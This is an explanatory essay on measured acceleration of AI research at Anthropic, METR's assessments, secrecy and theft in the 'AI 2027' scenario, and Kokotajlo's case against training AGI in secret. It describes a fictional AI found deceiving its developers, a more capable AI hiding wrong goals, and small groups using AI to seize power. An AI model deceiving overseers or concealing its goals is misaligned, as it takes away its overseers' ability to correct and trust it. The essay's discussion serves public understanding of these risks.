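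METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold with the models it had in mid-July, though it later said it had not. On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones.

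The 1.9 may overstate the acceleration, because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI may improve unusually fast, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Part of the acceleration could also come from methods that everyone has. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which spread quickly between companies. However, METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when reasoning models were already arriving, so those models can't easily account for all of the acceleration.

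Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who feared giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic therefore disclosed that its research had sped up but withheld the explanation. It evidently thinks rivals could use the explanation, although it was also preparing to sell shares and so had commercial reasons for caution.

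So far the speed-up does not seem to have given Anthropic a large lead. If it had worked at 1.9 times the old pace for a year while everyone else stayed at the old pace, it would have gained about 11 months on them, measured at the old pace. But in an essay of 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave rough estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The most likely explanation is that rivals have sped up too, by using AI themselves or by copying, though the index may also exaggerate Anthropic's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's finding is consistent with what OpenAI has said about its own work.

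### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A company could double its pace of research once and then stay at that pace. For research to keep accelerating, each new model must speed it up by more than the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement slows it down.

Suppose the first new model takes four months, every new model doubles the speed of research, and each takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The second model then takes three months, the third 2.25, and so on, and the company would pass through any number of generations within 16 months. In reality something would stop it, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. If each model instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes five months and the third more than six, so new models arrive more and more slowly even though research keeps getting faster.

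In the accelerating case, a rival on the same path four months later falls far behind in the number of new models it has finished, even though the delay stays at four months. After 11 months the leader has finished four new models and the rival two. After 15 months the leader has finished nine and the rival four. This can happen even if the rival has good spies throughout.

The doubling METR has measured so far is compatible with either case. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Nearly all the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a possible result of automating AI research,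 but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how alarmed some forecasters have since become. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all". Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. His warning is striking because he had argued for gradual change, but he did not withdraw his economic objections. Even most people who worry about such things expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

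Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the state of the art for research on future models, except for safety work. To slow the loop down, Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. In the accelerating example, a 90-day wait would keep successive models at least about three months apart, so a leader four months ahead could never be more than two models ahead. A company that secretly broke the rule would gain even more because its competitors would be waiting.

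Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leads are a few months, which suggests he does not think Anthropic has a long lead.

### Secrecy and theft in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps its best models private and uses them to speed up its own research. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of one of these models. China stays close behind OpenBrain but doesn't overtake it, because China has fewer chips. Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them, and a whistleblower tells the public. By then China is about two months behind,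 and OpenBrain's narrow lead becomes the main argument against slowing down.

Secrecy in the scenario therefore works for months against the public but fails against the one rival with excellent spies, as it did in the Manhattan Project. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called such a theft "quite plausible". According to a summary of the interview, he also said that security experts at major AI companies had told him China had probably already penetrated those companies. This account is second-hand and outsiders can't check it, but security staff have little reason to exaggerate their own failure. The scenario's figure of two months is a guess.

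### Could outsiders notice?

A company that automated its research in secret would need enormous data centres, but the leading companies have already built or ordered these. Anyone can buy satellite pictures of them, but a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips serve customers or run experiments. An outsider could try to calculate how much computing the customers use and see whether too much is left over, but that requires knowing how many customers there are and how much computing each answer takes. Companies publish little about either.

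Hiring might also reveal that a company has automated its research. Field and colleagues quote a professor who expects that once people slow the work down, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". A company that suddenly stopped recruiting researchers would attract attention, but it could say it wanted a smaller and better team, or move people to other projects without dismissing anyone.

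Products are a clearer sign if the company keeps releasing its best models, because each would improve on the last by a wider margin. To hide its progress, the company could sell weaker versions and keep the best for internal use. An employee could then raise the alarm, but people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that they might ignore the warning. To be believed, the employee would probably need records of the model at work or internal messages about it, and a secretive company would watch for anyone copying those.

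The public did not learn from any of these signs that Anthropic's research had sped up. Anthropic invited METR in, and it disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale that it had met its threshold. Investors can force some information out of a company, at least one that needs the stock market. But METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent, as Mother Jones points out, and a company with something to hide would not have consented.

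### Kokotajlo's case against building it in secret

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues that nobody should automate AI research in secret, even if it is possible. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after developing it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer because they would fear rivals, public anger and being shut down.

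His first objection is that only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to believe. He thinks they would probably miss something. If the AI is more capable than they are and hides that it has the wrong goals, a single mistake could be catastrophic.

His second objection is that the same few people would have unprecedented power even if the AI did exactly what they wanted. They could use it to take over the American government. He expects they would have told the president, because a president who had approved the project would see any whistleblower as a traitor.

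He used to believe the opposite, because he thought openness would start a race that somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were racing about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out whatever the American public knew. He notes that the Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

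He proposes that companies publish the test results of their best internal models, let at least ten thousand outside researchers study those models under supervision, and explain to the public why they believe the models are safe. He does not want them to publish the models' weights. According to Lawfare, his group's later proposal, "AI 2040", has the United States and China watch each other's AI research closely so that neither has to race against an imagined lead.

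The best reply to his argument is that publication would help rivals other than China. China may have spies in every important laboratory, but a smaller American company or a developer of open-weight models probably does not, and would learn something new from the published information. McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report on these grounds, arguing that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster and so make the dangers worse.

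This is a good reason to withhold methods, but Kokotajlo's proposals mostly concern disclosing what the models can do and whether they are safe. Such disclosures unavoidably reveal something about methods too. OpenAI revealed little more about o1 than its abilities, and DeepSeek matched it 130 days later. If ten thousand researchers had access to an unreleased model, any of them could leak information, and some might train their own models on its outputs. So his plan would probably shorten the leading developer's advantage by weeks or months. He thinks the plan is worth these drawbacks because many more people could look for faults in the models, and because a tiny group would find it harder to seize power if the rest of society knew what was happening.
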